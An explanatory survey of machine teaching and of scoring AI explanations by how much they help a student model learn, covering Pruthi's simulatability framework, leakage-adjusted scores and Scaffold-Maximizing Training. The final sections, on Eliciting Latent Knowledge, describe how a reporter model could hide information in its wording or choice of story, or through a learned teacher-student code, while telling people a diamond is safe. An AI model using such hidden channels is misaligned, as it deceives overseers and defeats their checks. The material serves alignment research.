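A teacher who knows how the student learns can use fewer examples than the teaching dimension suggests. Zhu and colleagues show that two points are enough to teach a support vector machine any flat boundary, whether the inputs have two features or 4,096. The teacher places the points on opposite sides of the boundary, at equal distances from it, with the line between them crossing it at a right angle. A student that learns differently could fit both points with a very different boundary.

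An even simpler case involves a student that learns the slope θ of a line through the origin. From one example (x, y), it estimates

θ = xy / (x² + λ),

where λ is a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. The teacher wants the student to learn a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1. In Zhu and colleagues' example, it shows the point (1, 2), from which this student learns exactly 1. The point is false, since a line with slope 1 passes through (1, 1). The teacher has exaggerated y to cancel the penalty.

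The same formula gives the result for students with other penalties, and for a teacher who shows a true point further out, (10, 10).

| Student's penalty λ | Slope learned from the false point (1, 2) | Slope learned from the true point (10, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

If a researcher tested only the student with λ = 1, the false example would score better. A learning gain therefore depends on both the teacher and what the student already assumes. Testing the same explanation on students it wasn't designed for can expose this kind of tuning, as it does here. This test provides weaker evidence if the students all share an assumption, because a false explanation that relies on that assumption could then raise all their scores.

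Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher that must give the same examples to many different students usually can't teach them all perfectly. It can aim for the best result for the worst student or for the average one. If the teacher doesn't know λ, it can ask the student for predictions and estimate λ from the answers. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), the teacher asks such questions to build a virtual copy of the student, then uses the copy to plan its next examples.

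Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that needs even less knowledge. The teacher assumes only that the right rule is among those the student can learn. Filho, Laber and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Constrained Learning*, describe a version of it:

1. The teacher gives every example in a labelled pool a weight.
2. The student returns its current model, and the teacher finds the examples that the model gets wrong.
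3. The teacher doubles the weights of those examples until they add up to more than 1.
4. It draws a small batch according to the weights, adds it to the student's training set, and returns to step 2.

The teacher becomes more likely to show an example each time the student gets it wrong, so it can respond to the student's assumptions without knowing them. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on real datasets in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*. With two kinds of student built from decision trees, the teacher needed significantly fewer examples than random selection to reach a given accuracy on the training data. But it did worse than random selection when they limited training time instead of the number of examples. The teacher has to check the whole pool and retrain the student in every round, so a student can need fewer examples and still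 take longer to learn.

### Choosing examples for a person

A person's assumptions are harder to write down than a penalty λ. Choosing examples for people, such as photographs or chess positions that illustrate a concept, requires guessing what they will infer. Bayesian teaching makes this guess explicit. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides the method into four parts: the fact about the AI model that the person should learn, the explanation, a model of how the person infers the fact from the explanation, and a rule for selecting explanations.

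Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used it to explain ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. For an image d that the network labels y, the probability of selecting a set of examples E is

P(select E) ∝ P(student model answers y | d, E).

The most useful examples are therefore the ones most likely to lead the simulated student to the network's own answer, even if that answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues applied the same principle to individual pixels, which produced saliency maps.

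Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one the network had chosen. One group of 66 people also saw two helpful examples from each category, with saliency maps on all the images. A control group of 76 saw only the photograph and the category names. Each person judged about 150 photographs, two-thirds of which the network had misclassified, and received no feedback.

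| | Control group | Group with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Photographs the network got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Photographs the network got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

People in the control group mostly expected the network to see what they saw, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. As the other two rows show, they therefore predicted the network's correct answers well and its mistakes badly, so their overall score only looks like guessing. The explanations made people more willing to predict a mistake, but this also made them miss some of the network's correct answers.

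It is less clear what people learned about the network. The method chose each set of examples using the network's answer to the photograph in question, so the examples could reveal that answer. The simulated student was a modified ResNet-50, so from the start it represented images much as the network did. A person may draw different conclusions from the same four pictures than the student did.

The gain also depends on how often the network was wrong in the test. If the accuracy rates in the last two rows stayed the same, the explanations would help only when the network misclassified more than about 36% of the photographs. If the network were right 90% of the time, the control group would score 80.0% and the group with explanations 75.4%. People would then predict the network's answers better by keeping their original assumption that it classifies photographs as they would.

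## Experiments with networks as students

A researcher can train the same network twice from the same starting point, once with explanations and once without, and can give it thousands of examples each time. People can't unlearn what they have seen, and few will study more than a few dozen examples. Pruthi and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which people studied only 16 or 32 examples, and the differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant. In their own framework, released in 2020 and published in 2022, networks can take the place of people.

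A teacher labels n inputs. One student trains on pairs (xᵢ, ŷᵢ), where ŷᵢ is the teacher's output for input xᵢ and may be wrong. An identical student trains on triples (xᵢ, eᵢ, ŷᵢ), where eᵢ is an explanation of that output. Both students then label new inputs without explanations. The explanations' score is the second student's accuracy on these inputs minus the first's.

Pruthi and colleagues compare the student to someone trying to predict a university's admission decisions from past applications and decisions. If the committee had given its reasons for each past decision, that person might predict future ones better. A stock reason such as "We received far too many applications" wouldn't help, because it adds no information to the decision. The score depends on the student and on the training set size, n, so they recommend averaging over several kinds of student and several values of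 n.

### Two ways to train on highlighted words

Ordinary training does not include explanations, so the experimenter has to decide how the student will use them. In the classification experiments, each explanation is a set of highlighted words.

Attention regularisation acts on the student's attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different words. Let α_exp be a distribution spread evenly over the highlighted words, with almost nothing on the rest, and let α_student be the student's own attention. The student minimises

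prediction loss + λ · KL(α_exp ‖ α_student).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more, and λ sets its weight. At test time the student has no highlights, but its attention should still fall on similar words.

Multitask learning gives the student a second task. For each training text, it has to predict both the teacher's label and which words the explanation highlights, so it minimises

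−Σ [log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) + log p(eᵢ | xᵢ)].

Both predictions use the same internal layers, so learning to find the highlighted words can improve the representation the student uses to predict the label. If the highlights have nothing to do with the label, learning to find them shouldn't help.

### Highlights from people

Pruthi and colleagues started with highlights made by people to check that students could learn from explanations at all. The student was BERT-base, a pretrained language model, and its task was to reproduce people's verdicts on film reviews.

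| How the student used the highlights | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Multitask learning | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

The student needed half as many reviews, as described earlier, when it was trained with attention regularisation. With multitask learning, the same highlights added nothing at 600 reviews and 1.4 points at 1,200, probably because the student needs more examples to learn the highlighting task. Someone who tried only multitask learning on 600 reviews would have wrongly concluded that the highlights were useless.

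The training method also matters in question answering, where the explanations link phrases in a question to phrases in a passage that refer to the same thing. For a question about who plays Mabel's voice on *Gravity Falls*, the explanation links "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" in the passage. The student's F1 score measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. After 500 examples without explanations, the student scored 28.9. Attention regularisation raised this to 31.2, but it treats the explanation as a list of important words and loses the links between them. A training loss that directed attention from each question phrase to the matching phrase in the passage raised the score to 37.3.

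The researchers also deliberately damaged the film-review highlights, deleting each one with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained students on the results. Accuracy fell as the probability of deletion rose, with a correlation of −0.72. This confirms that the score responds to the quality of an explanation, but only in a simple sense, as they acknowledge. Deleting highlights makes an explanation less complete without making it false. Moving the highlights to plausible but wrong words would have been a harder test.

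### Ranking seven attribution methods

Pruthi and colleagues then used a network as the teacher, the sentiment classifier mentioned earlier, which was itself a BERT-base model. Seven attribution methods scored the words in each review:

- LIME removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.
- Gradient norm and gradient × input measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation.
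- Integrated gradients add up this sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the real one.
- Layer conductance traces importance through one of the teacher's internal layers.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the input with its response to a blank reference.
- Attention uses the teacher's own attention weights.

The researchers kept the top 10% of words from each method so that every explanation had the same length. They added two controls, one of which highlighted random words. The other encoded the teacher's verdict by highlighting the first tenth of a review if the verdict was positive and the second tenth if it was negative.

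The table gives simulation accuracy for four students. BERT-large is a bigger version of BERT-base, and a BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions.

| Explanation | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT-large, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, multitask learning, 4,000 reviews |
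| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 78.2% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| Label-encoding | 82.8% | 90.3% | 68.0% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.7% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Gradient norm | 91.6% | 92.9% | 79.0% | 77.3% |
| Gradient × input | 91.7% | 93.0% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 93.6% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 93.4% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
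| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.4% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 94.0% | 81.1% | 78.1% |

Attention did best overall, followed by integrated gradients. The BERT students had little room for improvement, so their scores rose only a little, but explanations let them learn from far fewer examples. BERT-base did slightly better after 1,000 reviews with attention highlights than after 4,000 without explanations (93.6%).

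Under attention regularisation, the label-encoding control lowered the BERT-base student's score by 8.7 points. The student had learned to concentrate its attention on the opening of each review, which has no special connection to the reviewer's verdict.

The last column is less reassuring because the controls also raised accuracy. For the BiLSTM without attention, highlighting random words added 4.7 points and the label-encoding highlights added 6.3. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the label-encoding gain was still larger than those from LIME, both gradient methods and DeepLIFT. Perhaps any second task helps this student a little. Random highlights are therefore a fairer baseline than no highlights. Against that baseline, the gain from layer conductance shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.7, and DeepLIFT does worse than random highlights.

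Attention explanations might also have an unfair advantage, since attention regularisation trains the student to copy attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues reply that these explanations also help the BiLSTM that has no attention mechanism. They do, but two other methods helped it more with 4,000 reviews. With 8,000 reviews, attention explanations helped most, and the student reached 88.3%, against 86.4% with random words.

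For question answering, the teacher was SpanBERT, a model that produces both an answer and links between phrases, which served as explanations. With 250 examples, the explanations raised the student's F1 score by 7.9 points from 25.0. The gain fell to 2.9 points at 4,000 examples and disappeared at 16,000, although the explanations were no less accurate. With that many examples, the student could apparently learn from the answers alone what it would have learned from the links. Experiments of this kind therefore need to compare explanations when the student has few examples.

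### Leakage when the student sees the explanation at test time

Several rival designs let the student see the explanation during the test. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as communication between an explainer and a "layperson". The explainer sees an input and a classifier's output, and sends a message of words taken from the input. The layperson, usually a simple linear model, sees only the message and guesses the classifier's output. The explainer's score, called the communication success rate, is the share of inputs for which the layperson guesses correctly. With ten-word messages from film reviews, random words scored 67.3%, a gradient method 86.3% and attention 93.1%.

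Pruthi and colleagues object that an explainer could get a perfect score with a code like the one described earlier. Treviso and Martins knew of this risk. They kept the layperson simple because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. They also banned very common words from the messages of explainers trained to raise the score.

The explainer can also leak the classifier's verdict without a code. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "wonderful", and the explainer knows the verdict was negative. If it sends "dull", the layperson will guess correctly. The word may well have influenced the classifier, but the layperson would have guessed just as well from any negative word the explainer picked after seeing the verdict.

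The problem is worse for explanations in sentences, which often state their conclusion. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85% of the time for a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time for SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider this leakage a fault in itself, but they tried to correct for it in the score.

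Their simulator, a language model called T5, predicts the teacher's output three times: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the last prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups, the gain G is the simulator's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two gains:

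LAS = ½ (G_leaking + G_non-leaking).

Adjusting for leakage can give explanations that seemed helpful a negative score. With one model's explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the model's outputs on SNLI, but the explanations' adjusted score was −15.8 points because those that didn't leak the output tended to make the simulator less accurate. Explanations written by people had adjusted scores of 4.3 points on SNLI and 14.7 on the common-sense questions.

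The plain average gives both groups the same weight, however few explanations one of them contains. If 970 of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half the score. If all 1,000 leak, the score is undefined, and Pruthi and colleagues point out that it can be high when all but one leak. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats the objection that averaging can fail when leakage is frequent.

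Sorting the explanations correctly is also hard. Hase and colleagues took the simulator's place on 600 examples. They could guess the answer from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. These missed leaks go into the non-leaking group, which is usually the smaller one, so each has more weight in the score. *RORA* (2024), which proposes a more robust score, found that earlier measures, including this one, were highly sensitive to explanations that only restate or paraphrase the answer.

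In machine translation, information at test time can have a large effect on the student's score. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, inserted a teacher's attribution maps into a student's attention during both training and testing. Each map has a row for every word of the original sentence and a column for every word of its translation, so before the student has produced anything, it has the length of the translation and hints about which original word to translate next. From French to English, maps from one attribution method raised the student's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 35.9 points.

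Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe this as an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare attribution methods. Even the results of that comparison depended on which model was the teacher. Attention maps from Marian-MT were among the most helpful, but those from mBART, a larger model, made translation from German worse under three of the four ways of inserting them.

### Shortcuts that remain without test-time explanations

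Withholding explanations during the test removes the most obvious leak, but a student may still ignore the explanations or use them for the wrong purpose. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows both problems in experiments that use language models as students. The student reads examples of the teacher's outputs, with explanations, in its prompt, then predicts the teacher's outputs for new texts without explanations. The teacher was wrong on half of these texts, so a student that always gave the correct answer would match the teacher 50% of the time.

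Students that saw only the class names, without examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a student has to agree with the teacher on at least 40% of its mistakes. Language models evidently tend to make similar mistakes, so even a score well above 50% doesn't prove that a student has learned anything about this particular teacher.

The quality of the explanations often made little difference. In one test, the students sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method associated "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The students averaged 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped more when the student had to separate closely related emotions such as anger and annoyance, where its own knowledge was less useful. The students had at most 15 billion parameters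 and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" can stop students from relying on prior knowledge, because they then have to work out what each label means. The researchers tested an explanation that only attached the word "surgeon" to Class_0 and contained no information about how the teacher recognises surgeons. It beat every other method that explained the teacher through concepts. They recommend including this baseline in any test that hides the class names, and testing on many of the teacher's mistakes.

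### Could the teacher just send its weights?

Even if students get no explanations at test time, a teacher could still send all its weights as the explanation during training. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues allow only formats that people can read, and they use students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, so the students couldn't use copied weights directly.

This rules out literal copying, but a readable format can still carry much more information than a person would take from it. There are about 10²⁷ ways to highlight 20 words in a 200-word review, so the choice of words can carry about 90 bits, while a positive or negative verdict carries at most one. The extra capacity matters little for methods like integrated gradients, which weren't designed to help a student, but it would matter more for explanations trained to raise the score.

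Varying the students doesn't help if they can all use information that people can't. In a small trial with crowdworkers as students, Pruthi and colleagues found no significant difference between attention, LIME and random highlights.

### Different students, different rankings

To see how much the ranking of explanations depends on the student, Pruthi and colleagues compared rankings from seven combinations of student and training method. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The average was 0.52, which they regard as high agreement. Ignoring ties, this means that two rankings agree on about 76% of pairs on average, so changing the student or training method would reverse nearly a quarter of the comparisons between explanations.

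The rankings agree most clearly at the top, where attention and integrated gradients usually did well. The rankings of other methods varied widely. Under multitask learning, DeepLIFT ranked second when the student was BERT-large but tied for last with the label-encoding control when the student was BERT-base.

They also compared their rankings with two measures of faithfulness that involve no student. Comprehensiveness is how much the teacher's confidence falls without the highlighted words, and sufficiency is how much it falls with only those words. The correlation with the student-based rankings averaged 0.39 but varied widely. Rankings from the BiLSTM without attention had a correlation of 0.76 with sufficiency, while the correlation for BERT-large under attention regularisation was −0.06.

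LIME came first on both faithfulness measures but rarely did well with students. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the measures favour LIME because it builds its explanations from texts with missing words, and the measures test the teacher on the same sort of text. The teacher never trained on such texts, so its reaction to them may not reflect how it treats normal reviews, and neither ranking can be the standard for judging the other.

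A method's score may depend partly on how well its output suits the student. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another network to reproduce the attribution maps from each method. The more accurately this network reproduced the three highest attributions for each translated word, the more the maps helped the translation student. A faithful map with an irregular pattern could therefore score poorly just because it is hard to reproduce.

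The student's ability also matters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. Other models then used these explanations to predict how changing the prompt would affect the behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they were specific and confident but often wrong.

### Written explanations and language-model students

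Highlighted words are easy to compare because they share a format. Hong and Roth wanted to compare attributions with reasons that a language model writes itself, so they put both into sentences. One version used a template to report the most influential sentence or word in a passage, such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'." In another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution in more fluent prose. The models wrote their own reasons either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning beforehand.

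They tested these explanations in two ways. In the judge-based test, described earlier, GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to another question about the same passage. In the student-based test, they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate the teacher. Every student had to write an answer and a line of reasoning, but only some were trained on the teacher's explanations. At test time, all students saw only the passage and the new question.

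The table gives the gain in exact matches with the teacher's answers, in percentage points, for two of the three teachers.

| Explanation | Llama: judge | Llama: student | Mistral: judge | Mistral: student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
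| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped in both tests. The most influential sentence helped the judge a great deal but did not help the trained student. Hong and Roth conclude that the judge-based test measures whether an explanation is immediately useful, while the student-based test measures whether a model can learn from it.

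The difference may have a simpler explanation. Their judge prompts contain the two questions and the teacher's first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence may be the only part of the passage the judge gets, while the student gets all of it. In line with this, even a randomly chosen sentence improved the judge's predictions of Llama by 4.5 points. The attribution method clearly picked more useful sentences than chance, but some of the judge's gain probably came from help with the passage, as with step-by-step reasoning.

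Hong and Roth also calculated the rank correlation between the two tests for each type of explanation. It was strongly positive for step-by-step reasoning and weak or negative for the templates. Each correlation uses only six values, from three teachers and two closely related accuracy measures, so the gains are better evidence than the correlations.

A student can also gain from written reasoning without following the argument. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) studied small models trained on a larger model's reasoning as well as the answers. When the reasoning came after the answer in the training text, scrambling the reasoning's words left the gain about the same. A handful of words chosen by an attribution method worked about as well as the full text. At least in that arrangement, the gain must have come from which words appeared and not from how the reasoning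 connected them.

### Explanation-enhanced distillation

The same mechanism can be used to build better students instead of to grade explanations. In ordinary distillation, a small network imitates a larger one's soft labels. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, added a second goal for image classifiers, which was to produce similar explanations. These were heatmaps of the image regions that supported the teacher's answer. The student minimises

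distillation loss + λ · (1 − similarity of the two heatmaps).

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the gain again shrank as the training data grew. With 50 images per category, matching the heatmaps raised the student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% and its agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full dataset, accuracy stayed at 71.8% and agreement rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

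Another experiment tested whether the student used the same parts of the image as the teacher. In the training photographs, waterbirds nearly always appeared over water and landbirds over land, so a student could do well by relying on the background. The teacher had been specially trained to use the bird. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the students on photographs with the backgrounds swapped. Ordinary distillation produced 61.8% agreement with the teacher, and heatmap matching raised this to 69.1%.

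That is better evidence than a gain on familiar images, because the student followed the teacher more closely after the bird was separated from its background. But this didn't require a readable explanation, since ReviewKD, an earlier method that trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations, reached 70.1% agreement on the same photographs.

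## Explanations optimised to help a student

The experiments so far used the learning gain to grade existing explanations. A program can also use the gain as a training target, adjusting the explanations so that the student learns better. This should produce more helpful explanations, but it rewards any explanation that helps the student, even one that is false of the teacher or that a person can't read.

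### Scaffold-Maximizing Training

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) turned Pruthi and colleagues' framework into a training method called Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT). In education research, scaffolding is support that a teacher adds to help a pupil learn. In SMaT, the support is a set of importance scores for the parts of each training input, which the student does not receive at test time.

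The method has an inner loop and an outer loop, and the teacher T stays fixed throughout. The inner loop trains a student S with parameters θ to minimise

L_sim(S(x), T(x)) + β · L_expl(student's explanation, teacher's explanation).

L_sim measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. L_expl is the KL divergence between two sets of importance scores, one read from the student's attention and one supplied by the explainer. β sets the weight of L_expl. Attention regularisation works in much the same way, but with a fixed explainer.

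In SMaT the explainer has adjustable parameters φ. Different explanations produce a different trained student, so the student's final parameters depend on φ, written θ*(φ). The outer loop looks for the φ that minimises

L_sim(S_θ*(φ)(x), T(x))

on inputs that the student did not train on, without explanations. Solving this exactly would mean training a new student after every small change to the explainer, so Fernandes and colleagues use an approximation:

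1. The student takes one training step with the current explanations.
2. It takes another step as a trial. The program calculates how a slight change in the explainer would have altered the student's loss on held-out inputs after this step.
3. The explainer moves in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. The program discards the trial step and goes back to step 1 with the same student.

The explainer can only reweight what the teacher already computes. A transformer, the usual design for language models, contains many attention heads, each of which scores the words of a text in its own way. The teacher for film reviews had 12 layers of 4 heads, or 48 in all. Researchers often average the heads to get one explanation, or pick a head that looks sensible. SMaT learns a weight λ_h for each head h. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If s_h is the list of scores that head h gives to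 the words, the explanation is

softmax(Σ λ_h s_h),

where softmax converts scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

Suppose one head gives the words in "a dull film" scores of 0, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0 and 2. With equal weights on the heads, "dull" and "film" each get 42% of the explanation. If the outer loop moves all the weight to the first head, "dull" gets 79%.

The weights are the same for every review, which leaves the explainer little room to encode the label in the words it highlights. Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer to raise a listener's score, but theirs was more flexible. According to Fernandes and colleagues, direct training of this kind sometimes produced explainers that leaked the label by selecting only punctuation marks or words like "the". A SMaT explainer could do this only if some of the teacher's heads already attended to different punctuation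 in positive and negative reviews.

### How much the students gained

The table gives simulation accuracy on film reviews, as the median of five students.

| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Gradient norm | 81.7% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Gradient × input | 84.8% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
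| Attention, last layer averaged | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Attention, all heads averaged | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Attention, learned with SMaT | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

With 500 reviews, the learned explanations added 9.8 points, just over half of the possible gain. Students with them did better after 500 reviews than students without any did after 2,000, so they needed less than a quarter as many examples. The advantage over ordinary attention was much smaller at 2,000 reviews, where averaging the last layer's attention came within 1.4 points of the learned explanations.

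The figure of 500 somewhat overstates the saving, because it excludes the teacher's outputs on held-out reviews, which the outer loop also needs. The student never trains on these outputs directly, but they influence the 48 weights that shape its training. The explainer also learned alongside one particular student, so a student with a different architecture might gain less from the same weights, just as the false point (1, 2) worked only for a student with the right penalty.

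The scores also reveal little about whether students picked up the teacher's mistakes, because the teacher judged 91% of the test reviews correctly.

Gradient explanations often made students worse. In the table, all three kinds lowered accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 reviews, though the gradient norm lowered it by less than half a point. The harm was greater on a task where the teacher rated translation quality and students were scored on how closely their ratings correlated with the teacher's. After 4,200 examples, the correlation was 0.772 for students without explanations, 0.692 with gradient × input, 0.709 with integrated gradients and 0.863 with SMaT.

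The gradient norm, however, did very well on translations. It reached 0.854 with 4,200 examples and 0.864 with 8,400, while SMaT fell slightly to 0.856 with the larger set. Fernandes and colleagues attribute that reversal to which examples the students happened to receive. The results could also reflect how well each kind of explanation suited the students, whose own explanations always came from their attention. A gradient map is calculated differently, and forcing a student's attention to match it may interfere with learning even if the map is accurate.

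On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the differences were modest. With 2,250 photographs, students scored 81.2% without explanations, 82.5% with averaged attention and 83.1% with SMaT. With 9,000 photographs, SMaT and averaged attention were nearly equal, at 86.0% and 85.9%. Integrated gradients lowered accuracy at every size, by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points.

Optimising explanations for the student doesn't guarantee a gain. SMaT normalises its head weights with sparsemax, which sets many of them to exactly zero. When Fernandes and colleagues replaced sparsemax with softmax, which keeps every head active, the correlation on the translation task fell from 0.863 to 0.744, below the 0.772 that students reached with no explanations.

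### Agreement with people's reasons

Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether the learned explanations resembled the ones people give. For film reviews, they compared the explanations with passages that annotators had highlighted as reasons for a verdict. They measured agreement by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen unhighlighted word. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

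SMaT reached 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the average of all heads, 0.65 for the gradient norm and 0.53 for integrated gradients. The best single head reached 0.75, but finding it required comparing every head with the annotators' highlights, which SMaT did not use. On translations, SMaT did about as well as the gradient norm: 0.66 against 0.67 for words in the original sentence, and 0.60 against 0.59 for words in the translation.

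No such highlights exist for CIFAR-100, so three volunteers ranked four heatmaps for each photograph by how closely each heatmap matched how they would explain a similar decision themselves. SMaT came first, averaged attention came second, and two gradient methods took the last two places. The sample was very small, and the volunteers ranked the heatmaps without trying to predict what the network would do.

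All these comparisons measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If the teacher had learned that reviews mentioning a certain actor are usually positive, a faithful explanation would highlight the actor's name. An annotator would leave the name out, so the explanation would get a lower score for including it.

The agreement with people is still informative, because training did not reward it. If the outer loop had produced a strange code, the highlighted words would probably have looked strange too. But the explainer had only 48 weights to adjust, so this is weak evidence about explainers with more freedom. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging explanations by simulation accuracy alone.

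### Training a language model to write explanations

A written explanation offers far more freedom than a set of head weights. *Teaching Teachers How to Teach* (2025), a blog post, proposes training a language model, the teacher, to write explanations of a piece of knowledge K. The teacher writes several candidates, and each one goes into a student's prompt. The student then answers questions about K, and a grader marks the answers. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write explanations like those that earned high marks.

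Earlier work used similar training to bring out abilities a student already had, such as solving mathematical problems. The blog post's method is meant to pass on knowledge that the teacher has and the student lacks, and it measures how good an explanation is by the student's score.

Any detail in the text can affect the student's score, including details that a human reader would overlook. If a paragraph has 30 places where either of two synonyms would do, the choice of synonyms can carry 30 bits, enough to pick out one message from about a billion. A student that never changes can use such a hidden message only if it can already decode it, but a teacher and student that train together could develop their own code.

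### Rewarding a reporter for being useful

Hidden channels were the main objection to a group of proposals for getting honest answers out of an AI system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People use its predictions to choose actions whose results look good, but some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is to get it to report that information.

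In the standard example, cameras film a diamond in a vault. A component called the reporter reads the prediction model's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. The direct translator reports what the prediction model has inferred, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and people can't label those cases.

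The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, ran a contest for solutions in early 2022. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, out of 197 entries. Many would reward a reporter for helping another AI. An auxiliary model receives the reporter's answers and uses them in a task, such as guessing the prediction model's activations, forecasting what the sensors will show next, or defending the sensors against tampering. The reporter's reward depends on how much its answers help:

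usefulness = auxiliary model's performance with the answers − its performance without them.

This is a learning gain in which the student, an auxiliary model, keeps the explanation at test time. The hope is that honest answers would help the student more than answers that simulate a human's. Suppose a diamond has gone but the video still shows it. A human simulator says the diamond is there, which the student could have guessed from the video, while a direct translator tells the student something new by saying that it has gone.

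Rewarding unpredictable answers alone would not work. A human simulator could use the prediction model's activations as random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, and its answers would vary just as much as honest ones. Rewarding usefulness looks better because a weak auxiliary model might be unable to infer the activations from such a story.

One counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its wording. It could answer every question as a person watching the video would, but choose phrases and sentence structures that encode facts about the activations. The auxiliary model would learn the code and perform well, but people would still get the wrong answer about the diamond.

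A reporter can also put the code in the answers themselves, by answering arbitrarily when people don't know the truth. Suppose it faces ten yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can check, and the true answer to each is yes nine times in ten. An honest answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, so ten of them carry at most about 4.7 bits. If the reporter ignores the truth and uses each answer as a digit in a binary code, the ten answers can carry 10 bits. A reward for useful information could therefore favour the code over honest answers.

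Some of the proposals aimed to close these channels by removing variation in wording, or by allowing only questions with a few possible answers, such as yes and no. They also required the answers to be consistent. A reporter that answers that a robber left through the door would also have to answer that the door opened, so it could no longer use each answer as an independent digit.

A reporter can get around these repairs by encoding information in which complete story it tells. If 1,024 consistent stories fit the video equally well, choosing one carries 10 bits. The story might include facts unrelated to everything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, which people could exclude by asking only relevant questions. But if someone may have tampered with the cameras, the video also leaves many relevant facts uncertain. One of these is whether any tampering took place,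 so the reporter may use its answer to that question as part of the code.

This counterexample makes the extra assumption that the reporter can find and encode suitable stories efficiently. Searching through every possible story might take more computation than telling the truth. The Alignment Research Center therefore gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated, and honourable mentions to proposals that simple codes defeated. Its list of prizewinners has 16 entries in this family, more than in any other.

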